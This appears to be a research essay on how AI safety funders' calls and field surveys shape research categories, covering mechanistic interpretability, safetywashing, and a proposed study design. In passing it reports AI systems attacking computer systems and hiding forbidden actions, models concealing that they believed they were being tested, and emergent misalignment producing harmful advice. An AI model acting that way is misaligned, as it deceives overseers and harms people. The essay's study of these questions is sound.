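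Outsiders can more easily recognise a heading that names a discipline. An economist who designs rules for auctions might find nothing that obviously fits among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won an Alignment Project grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Open Philanthropy might have funded them too, since it was willing to fund work outside its areas, but they would have had to see the connection to AI safety themselves.

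UK AISI's list describes some subjects in much more detail than others. UK AISI tells readers not to treat this as a sign of importance, because much of the difference comes from what its staff and collaborators happen to have worked on. Applicants may find this warning hard to follow, because well-explained subproblems make it easier to write a proposal.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so most applications were rejected at the first stage, where relevance was one of five criteria. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. These totals don't show which disciplines applied, so nobody outside the institute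 can tell whether its headings attracted the researchers from other fields it wanted.

The amount awarded is less clear than the number of projects. In February 2026 the government said that £27 million was available through the fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI later said on the project's home page that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million. Individual projects could receive up to £1 million, and a second round was due in the summer of 2026.

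### The calls of 2026

Several funders have tried to keep their lists from binding applicants too tightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. It groups its suggestions under three headings: making models safer to release openly, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk. The company calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". UK AISI takes a similar approach in its Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Proposals have to fit the institute's remit, and it "particularly" welcomes those in its priority areas. Applicants can't easily tell how much weight reviewers give to "particularly", so cautious ones will probably treat the priorities as requirements.

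Schmidt Sciences offered larger sums. A notice on an opportunities board, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, lists two funding tiers, one of up to $1 million and another from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years.

Other funders define the field differently from Open Philanthropy. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* describes a programme, with guidelines from the Foresight Institute, that awards $4.5–5.5 million a year in four areas. One of them is neurotechnology to help people integrate or compete with advanced AI, which was not among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. The same neuroscience project could therefore count as AI safety research for one funder and be outside the areas named by another.

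A call can also introduce a new category. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for research and other projects on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Its subject is governance, not technical research, but it shows how a heading can bring together people who may never have thought of themselves as sharing a field, such as specialists in chip supply chains, treaty verification and British science policy. They now have a common funder, a reading list and a section of the call devoted to "growing the field".

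Coefficient Giving seems to be relying less on open calls. After its AI governance call closed in January 2026, the foundation said in its *Request for Proposals* that staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. In September it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns". If staff define an initiative before looking for someone to run it, applicants have less room to relabel existing work, but staff also lose some of the information they would have gained from unexpected applications.

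### An international list and two kinds of gate

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including people from AI companies, government institutes and charities. They met in May, and the report followed in July, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. The steering committee of 14 included academics, a Singaporean official and the head of an industry body. When so many people have to agree on a document, it is probably easier to add material than to cut it, which may be one reason the report covers more of the field than the *Shallow review* does.

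The report provides no funding itself, but Casper and Mindermann hope it can inform research funding. To make it more useful to officials, they sort the same research a second time into seven policy areas, such as child safety, cyber misuse and AI agents in the economy. The technical part lists a method for filtering a model's training data under the design of AI systems, while the policy part lists it under child safety, biological and chemical security, and open-weight models (those that anyone can download). Someone seeking government money for data filtering could truthfully use any of those labels.

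A fellowship can tie a researcher to a category for longer than a single project. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, doctoral students can apply to extend their support each year if their research stays "focused on cooperative AI", which concerns how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. A student whose interests change therefore has a reason to return to the topic or to describe the new work as cooperative AI. The incentive is small, though, because the fellowship now pays $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no tuition or living costs.

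Conferences classify finished work. To meet the criteria of AAAI's alignment track, an author from another field has to find out what the alignment literature is, and surveys such as the *Shallow review* are an obvious place to look. No one appears to have checked whether submissions to the track cite these surveys.

### Where each list puts unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained AI model, such as knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus. Different lists group it with very different topics.

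| List | Where unlearning appears |
|---|---|
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* | A cross-reference under "Surgical model edits", within the section on controlling models |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Its own agenda under black-box safety, with a note that it mixes black-box and white-box methods |
| Open Philanthropy | "Robust unlearning", an unstarred area of adversarial machine learning; also an example of how to apply white-box techniques, which has a star |
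| Casper and Mindermann | Safety of open-weight models in the technical part; biological and chemical security, and open-weight models, in the policy part |

These differences could affect how an applicant describes a project. Suppose a researcher removes knowledge of viruses from a model by finding and altering the parts that store it. She could accurately call the project either robust unlearning or an application of white-box techniques. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to choose a starred area where possible, so she would do better to choose the white-box label. If many applicants followed this advice, the foundation would see strong demand for white-box research and weak demand for unlearning, although the same projects could have supported either conclusion.

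The lists can also use the same word for different things. "Control the thing" was a main heading of the *Shallow review* in 2023 and 2024, and it included teaching AI systems human values. Redwood's control research assumes that those efforts may have failed. Casper and Mindermann use the word for monitoring systems and intervening in them after release. A program that compared headings would find "control" in all these lists and could easily overestimate how much they agree.

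### Which borrowing is documented?

The clearest case of borrowing is in the *Shallow review*, which since 2024 has marked which of 13 "orthodox" alignment problems each agenda might help to solve. The review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) credits these to a 2023 post by the researcher known as davidad, who listed the core problems of AI safety and how he hoped to solve them. The review therefore judges the whole field partly by problems that one researcher listed while explaining his own plans. It does warn readers that the problems are "noncanonical" and come from one particular view of the field.

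Counts based on the borrowed list can mislead a funder looking for neglected subjects. In 2025 the authors linked 29 agendas to the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals in unfamiliar situations, and none to the problem that a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. A funder can learn almost nothing from the zero about whether anyone is working on the second problem, because the authors had explained a year earlier that it was largely outside the review's scope.

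Other links between lists are looser. The 2025 review lists 18 other reviews and taxonomies, including Coefficient Giving's call, the Alignment Project and the Singapore Consensus. Its authors therefore knew about the funders' lists, but this doesn't show that they took any headings from them, and their account of how they drafted the headings doesn't mention funders. They also looked at other schemes for dividing up interpretability and decided that these were not useful for describing the field.

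AISI also encourages applicants to look for ideas in the lists of research areas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. An applicant who follows this advice will bring one organisation's categories into another's funding round. Nobody has reported how many applicants followed it.

The best evidence of how Coefficient Giving writes its lists is MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a junior placement with the foundation's technical safety team. The team made over $150 million in grants in 2025. The placement is for fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and one possible task is to write a section of a future call. This usually involves long literature reviews and gathering the opinions of many people outside the foundation. So the foundation uses existing descriptions of the field when it writes its lists, but the advertisement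 doesn't name any.

The foundation pays for the *Shallow review*, so it is plausible that its staff consult it, but this is undocumented. If they do, they would be reading a survey written by people who had read the foundation's previous call, and might take it as independent confirmation that their categories were right. A foundation can also pay for a survey because it helps newcomers, without using it to decide anything.

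### Similar headings and shared people

Similar headings are weak evidence of copying. The 2024 review lists "control evaluations" as an agenda, and Open Philanthropy's call the following year includes it as a starred area. The foundation may have borrowed the name from the review. But the review's 2023 edition attributed the work to Redwood, so both lists could have used the name already attached to Redwood's research.

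"Black-box" and "white-box" raise the opposite possibility, that the review took its terms from Open Philanthropy's call. The call used both terms in early 2025, and the review adopted them as its main division later that year. But engineers have long used these terms in software testing, and machine-learning researchers use them routinely. Without drafts or an account from the authors, we cannot tell whether the call influenced the review.

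The fictional titles in AE Studio's entry would make a better test. If one of them appeared in another survey or a funder's reading list, it was almost certainly copied from the review, directly or indirectly, because no such paper exists. Historians of maps use invented streets to detect copying in the same way. The test can only detect careless copying, and an entry is no longer useful for it once corrected.

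Categories could also spread between lists and funders through the people they have in common. The 2023 review lists Max Nadeau as a researcher on one of Redwood's agendas, and he is now a programme officer at Coefficient Giving. Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, commented on the 2025 *Shallow review*, as did two other contributors to the Consensus, Mary Phuong and Tan Zhi Xuan. Yoshua Bengio is on the Consensus steering committee and founded LawZero, a nonprofit. LawZero won one of the first Alignment Project grants for its "Scientist AI", which the 2025 review lists as an agenda.

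Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it seems. If three surveys name the same promising subject, a funder might think that three groups reached that view independently, when some of the same experts advised all three. Such overlap is not surprising or improper in a small field.

Direct evidence that newcomers use lists is limited. One commenter on the 2024 review said they had found an earlier map of AI governance invaluable and had since moved into technical alignment. They called having the whole field in one place "game-changing". Another had pointed several people to the previous year's edition. Commenters are unusually keen readers, and neither said that a heading had led them or anyone else to choose a particular topic. Programmes such as MATS could ask applicants which lists they had read and which topics they had considered before reading them. The answers would at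 least show whether newcomers use the lists to choose a subject or to find colleagues in one they have already chosen.

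## Have these categories changed AI safety research?

"Mechanistic interpretability" is the best-documented case of a category name spreading through AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* how Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers studying image-recognition models. Olah wanted to distinguish their search for circuits inside a model from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Researchers from the project later moved to Anthropic, where they switched to studying language models and kept using the name.

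A community of researchers was already studying the interpretability of language models. They had published detailed analyses since 2016, held a popular workshop since 2018 and had their own track at a leading conference since 2020. The newcomers often came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and many worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. The two groups used similar methods but had little contact.

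### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use the term with four meanings. The last two columns of the table show how each meaning applies to two invented pieces of research.

| Meaning | What counts | A language researcher's 2019 paper that alters a model's neurons and measures the effect on its answers | A newcomer's forum post that describes a model's internal activity without altering it |
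|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Anything from the community that grew up around the name | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

The two narrow meanings lead to opposite answers. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, ran into this problem in a popular 2022 guide to the field. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda counted the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with it.

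Many language researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer a half-joking explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They cite a Cornell Tech professor who had noticed that PhD applicants were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. They also point to millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

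Language researchers who adopted the name seem to have changed their label more than their work. They kept their interest in linguistics and in the mathematical theory of simple computing machines, both niche subjects among the newcomers, though some did take up the study of circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from language research, so they know the motives at first hand, but they don't compare anyone's papers from before and after the change of name.

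The label may have affected research more directly through what newcomers read. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on them could miss the earlier debate about probes, simple programs trained to read information off a model's internal activity. Critics had shown that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Language researchers complained publicly that newcomers kept reinventing their tools. If a student spends a year repeating a 2018 experiment because her guide left it out, the category has kept her from doing other research that year. But she might have missed the old papers anyway, because newcomers and language researchers met in different places and read different things.

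The name has since settled somewhat. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe scattered communities converging under it. They define mechanistic interpretability as one approach within interpretability, so the broadest of the four meanings has not become standard. They also trace its history to work from the 1980s, before the term existed, much as supporters of nanotechnology claimed two older Nobel Prizes. Saphra is one of the survey's authors, and Barez helped to organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, so the survey is partly the communities' own account of how they came together.

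### Safety tests that measure general ability

Tests can also have category names. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of AI models on benchmarks described as measuring safety and found that many of the scores were highly correlated with the models' general capabilities.

Suppose 30 models rank in almost the same order on a general exam and a "truthfulness" test. A company could then train a larger model, do no research on truthfulness, and report an advance in safety. The paper "Safetywashing" uses that word for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. The larger model may well be more truthful, so the improvement can be real. But researchers who want to help safety specifically would learn little from the test about whether they had succeeded.

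Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test scored at random, for example, would correlate with nothing. A high correlation also isn't evidence enough that anyone relabelled their work. Showing that would require finding teams that described a project as general research and later reported it as safety research, or benchmarks that changed category but kept the same questions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, have since applied the term "safetywashing" to a different complaint, the use of benchmarks as stand-ins for moral standards.

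The UK's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in 2025. It still funds alignment research and publishes on overseeing AI systems, as in its *Technical primer* (2026), so the new name is weak evidence that its research has changed subject.

### Did an early list create the field?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five problems, including reward hacking (a system finding a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check). Roytburg and Miller say it defined a technical research agenda from which alignment, control and interpretability emerged. If they are right, the paper is a very strong example of a list changing research.

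The list can't have produced interpretability research, which was already under way. According to Barez and colleagues' survey, computer scientists in 1986 were examining what individual parts of neural networks had learned, and by 2014 researchers were inspecting image-recognition models layer by layer. They were not doing this for the sake of AI safety. The list may still have given people in AI safety a reason to take up interpretability, or a way to justify it to funders.

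The other two cases are harder to judge. The list probably helped to spread the term "scalable oversight", and a term can help people find each other. If drafts survive, one could test whether the list also changed their research by comparing the five problems with similar ones that the authors considered but left out. If research on the five grew faster after 2016 than research on the others, the list would be a more plausible cause than the general growth of machine learning, though the authors may have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway.

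*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), describes four ways the field's ideas spread: online community-building (including careers advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Prizes come closest to targeted calls, because a sponsor names a problem and offers money for work on it. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues describe close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of monoculture, in which everyone comes to think alike.

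An ethnography like this is good for showing how an idea gets from a forum to a prize to a paper, but less good for showing what people would have studied without the prize. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately concentrate on one community, so they have no similar community without prizes to compare it with.

### Are safety and ethics separate fields?

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as biased decisions by systems already in use. They searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Of these, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both. They also report that 83.1% of co-author collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

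That figure probably leaves out many authors. The network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them matched keywords of both kinds. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. These percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the two. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%, without counting any collaborations that involve the mixed authors. So the division seems real among authors who stick to one vocabulary, but about half of the authors in the network use both.

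The study doesn't test whether categories or funding caused the division. People tend to write with colleagues from their own department or company and pick up their vocabulary. The keywords are labels too. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that ethicists who want "transparency" and safety researchers who want "interpretability" are both trying to understand opaque systems. If an ethicist changed her keywords to match a safety funder's, she would become a mixed author without changing her research.

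The result also depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition. If the definition is accepted, a paper on reducing bias in hiring software is safety research, and the division Roytburg and Miller measured is within one field.

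According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety expanded to include subjects such as technical AI governance in response to criticism of its narrow technical focus. Because that criticism came from outside the field, the change doesn't count as revision.

### Why interpretability teams changed direction

In 2023, Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate another model's internal activity into many distinct features that people can examine one by one. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite 11 follow-ups from roughly the following year. By the end of 2025, the *Shallow review* listed 44 outputs under "Sparse coding", more than under any other interpretability heading.

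In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress by experiment. An earlier post in the same series had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said the team was also influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

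In this case, the research changed before the lists did, though the review made the new name a category almost immediately. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts 30–60 full-time staff under the heading but only three outputs. The first is DeepMind's announcement, and another is a paper on auditing models for hidden objectives, by a large group that included Olah and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. A year later, Barez and colleagues made pragmatic interpretability one of six "orientations" in their survey.

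Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's explanation starts with what safety work now needs. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Another part of his explanation is that a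 complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable.

These reasons concern new models and incidents, but new tools have also made the change easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, published in May. One copy of a language model turns the numbers inside the model under study into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that text. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The company's plain-language account, *Natural Language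 Autoencoders* (2026), adds that the outputs of its earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, "don't speak for themselves".

The tool may not have caused the change in priorities, though. Lindsey is one of its authors, and the priorities were shifting throughout the year it appeared. The team may have built the tool because they already wanted something useful for audits.

The category could have played a part, since the review had created its heading a year earlier and put Lindsey's own paper under it. But his team works for a company that decides what it needs and whom to hire, and it doesn't have to win grants under a heading. Funders' and reviewers' categories should matter more to academics and independent researchers. It would be better evidence of an effect if these researchers started calling their sparse autoencoder papers "pragmatic", or running different experiments to suit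 the new heading.

Not everyone has moved in this direction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the outlook for understanding networks directly is much better than he had feared. Researchers turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. In the image model that many early studies used, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of them were. If he is right, years of work followed from a mistaken belief about neurons that spread without the help of a funder's list.

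Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that the field could lose some generous funding as a result. Language researchers who adopted the name for practical reasons would then have a reason to drop it. Richard Jones was asked whether nanoscientists would drop their label in similar circumstances. The question should be easier to answer for these language researchers, because most of their papers are free to read and the earlier ones show what they worked on before they adopted the name.

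### A result that became a category

"Emergent misalignment" is the clearest case of a category that grew out of a result. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported on models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made them behave badly much more widely. The 2025 *Shallow review* listed 17 outputs under "Emergent misalignment" and described it as a new agenda that had quickly led to a stream of work.

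A list is unlikely to have started this work, because Open Philanthropy opened its call only a few weeks before the result came out, and the review added its heading after the papers had appeared. The result was striking, and other researchers could look for the same effect in small models that anyone can download. It also raised obvious questions, such as which other kinds of training data would have the same effect and what changed inside the model.

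Funding could still have helped the subject grow, even though the list did not name it. Open Philanthropy was still taking applications when the result appeared, and it was willing to fund work outside its listed areas. If several of the 17 outputs acknowledge grants from the call, the money may have sped up the subject's growth.

The name may also have helped. It was in the original paper's title, so other researchers could show that their work was related by using the same two words. Some of them had probably already been studying how extra training can undo a model's safeguards, and may have adopted the name for experiments they would have run anyway. Reading each author's previous few papers would be a reasonable way to check this, and would take a few days for 17 outputs.

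Sparse autoencoders spread in much the same way, with a company's result prompting a rush of follow-ups. In both cases, researchers got a name at the same time as a method they could copy, so it is hard to say how much the name contributed. Without the method, though, there would have been little to follow up.

### Do lists favour work that is easy to name?

Lists mostly leave out work without a name, so they could steer people away from it. Students choose from the headings, funders see plenty of activity under them and pay for more, and the next edition describes those subjects in more detail. If this continues for several years, the field could end up with many small variations on a few well-named methods. The 44 outputs on sparse coding show that research can concentrate in this way, though Anthropic's result started that concentration and there is no sign that a list did.

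One reply is that without a list, newcomers would rely on something worse. A student at a university with no safety researchers would mostly hear about the companies and the people with the largest followings online. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field that depends heavily on trust and reputation, and a public list gives outsiders some of the information that insiders get from friends. A list can also include work that has no obvious category. The 2025 review put 19 outputs under "Other interpretability", two more than under "Emergent misalignment". A heading like "Other interpretability" doesn't help much in finding a particular subject, but the papers are at least on the list.

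Lists can also expose gaps, but these can be misleading. Pragmatic interpretability had three outputs and 30–60 people. A funder might conclude from the outputs alone that the subject badly needed money, or from the number of people alone that it had plenty. The low number of outputs mostly reflects how new the heading was, since other work on practical problems was listed under headings such as "Lie and deception detectors".

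The disagreement is mainly about what newcomers would do without a list. A list probably widens their choices if they would otherwise mostly copy famous groups, but it could narrow them if they would otherwise spend longer exploring and find problems of their own. A training programme could test this by giving half of its new participants a list and the other half a random selection of recent papers. After a month, judges who didn't know who had received the list could compare how varied the two groups' project proposals were. This would measure plans rather than research, but it would be inexpensive, and the programme could offer everyone the list afterwards.

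### A test using one funding call

Several easier sources of evidence about funding calls have problems. Acknowledgements and public databases such as Manifund's can link grants to papers, but they show only what winners published, not what they would have published otherwise. Winners who tell a funder that its call changed their plans may be right, but they also have a reason to please the funder. Counts of papers by area can mislead too, because a call that opened in early 2025 would seem to have caused the growth in work on emergent misalignment even if it had no effect.

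A better test would follow the winners of one funding call, the applicants who lost, and similar researchers who did not apply. The Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström had these three groups but scored only titles and abstracts, where a change in how research is labelled looks the same as a change in the research itself. The new test would score each paper's labels and content separately.

The first round of the UK institute's Alignment Project, which had about 800 applications and 60 winners, would be a good choice for the test.

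1. The institute asks applicants for permission to share their applications with researchers under a confidentiality agreement.
2. The researchers match each applicant with three people who did not apply but who had similar careers and had published similar work, judged by full texts as well as titles. They also match people on the kinds of AI model they use, because someone with access to a company's newest model can do different experiments.
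3. They collect each person's papers from the two years before the call and the three years after it.
4. One set of judges sees only titles, abstracts and keywords, and scores how closely each paper's wording matches the call, from 0 to 10. This is the label score.
5. Another set sees only the methods and results, with the call's favoured terms replaced by neutral ones. They score how closely the question, the systems studied and the measurements match the research that the call describes. This is the content score.

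Language models could do most of the scoring if people checked a sample. A useful test of the judges would be to rewrite some old abstracts in the call's vocabulary and leave the rest of each paper unchanged. The label scores should rise and the content scores should stay the same. If the content scores also rise, the judges are responding to wording, and the method needs fixing before anyone relies on it.

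For each score, let Δ be a group's average change from before the call to after it. Then

effect of applying = Δ(losing applicants) − Δ(matched non-applicants)

extra effect of winning = Δ(winners) − Δ(losing applicants)

Suppose the losing applicants' average label score rises from 3 to 6, while their matches' rises from 3 to 4. Both groups' content scores rise from 3 to 3.5. Applying then raises label scores by 2 points and leaves content scores unchanged, which would be clear relabelling. Changes that both groups share, such as the half-point rise in content scores, could come from new models, fashion, or non-applicants who read the call.

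| Result | Label score | Content score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants use the call's wording but do the same work | Rises more among applicants, whether or not they win | Changes equally in all groups | Relabelling |
| Writing an application changes people's research | Probably rises more among applicants | Rises more among applicants, whether or not they win | Redirection by the call |
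| The grant changes people's research | May rise in any group | Rises more among winners than among losing applicants | Redirection by the money |
| Everyone changes together, or nobody changes | Changes equally in all groups | Changes equally in all groups | Neither; shared change probably has another cause |
| Winners publish more, and losing applicants leave the field | Steady for each person | Steady for each person | Neither; this is selection |

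In the second row, some applicants may again have been moving toward the topic before the call opened, and the dates on their shared code would sometimes show this. The problem should be smaller here than in most sciences because AI researchers often post papers within months of starting a project, so anyone already moving toward the topic would usually have published something before the call.

A single call is large enough to test the effect of applying, but not a small effect of winning. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference one can reliably detect between groups of *m* and *n* people is about

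2.8 × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

standard deviations. Taking 800 applications with one researcher each, there would be 740 losing applicants and 2,220 matches, which gives 0.12. That is about the size of the shift among Swedish applicants, if the units are comparable. For the 60 winners and 740 losing applicants, it is 0.38. The fairest comparison for the winners is with the 41 people whom staff shortlisted and then turned down, because reviewers thought well of both, but there the figure is 0.57. Only a large effect of winning would show up, so other funders would need to run the same test on their own calls and pool the results.

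The same records could help show whether the call was part of a loop if, before each new round, staff wrote down which headings they were changing and why. For example, if they split a popular heading, the content scores would show whether that heading had attracted new research or only new wording.
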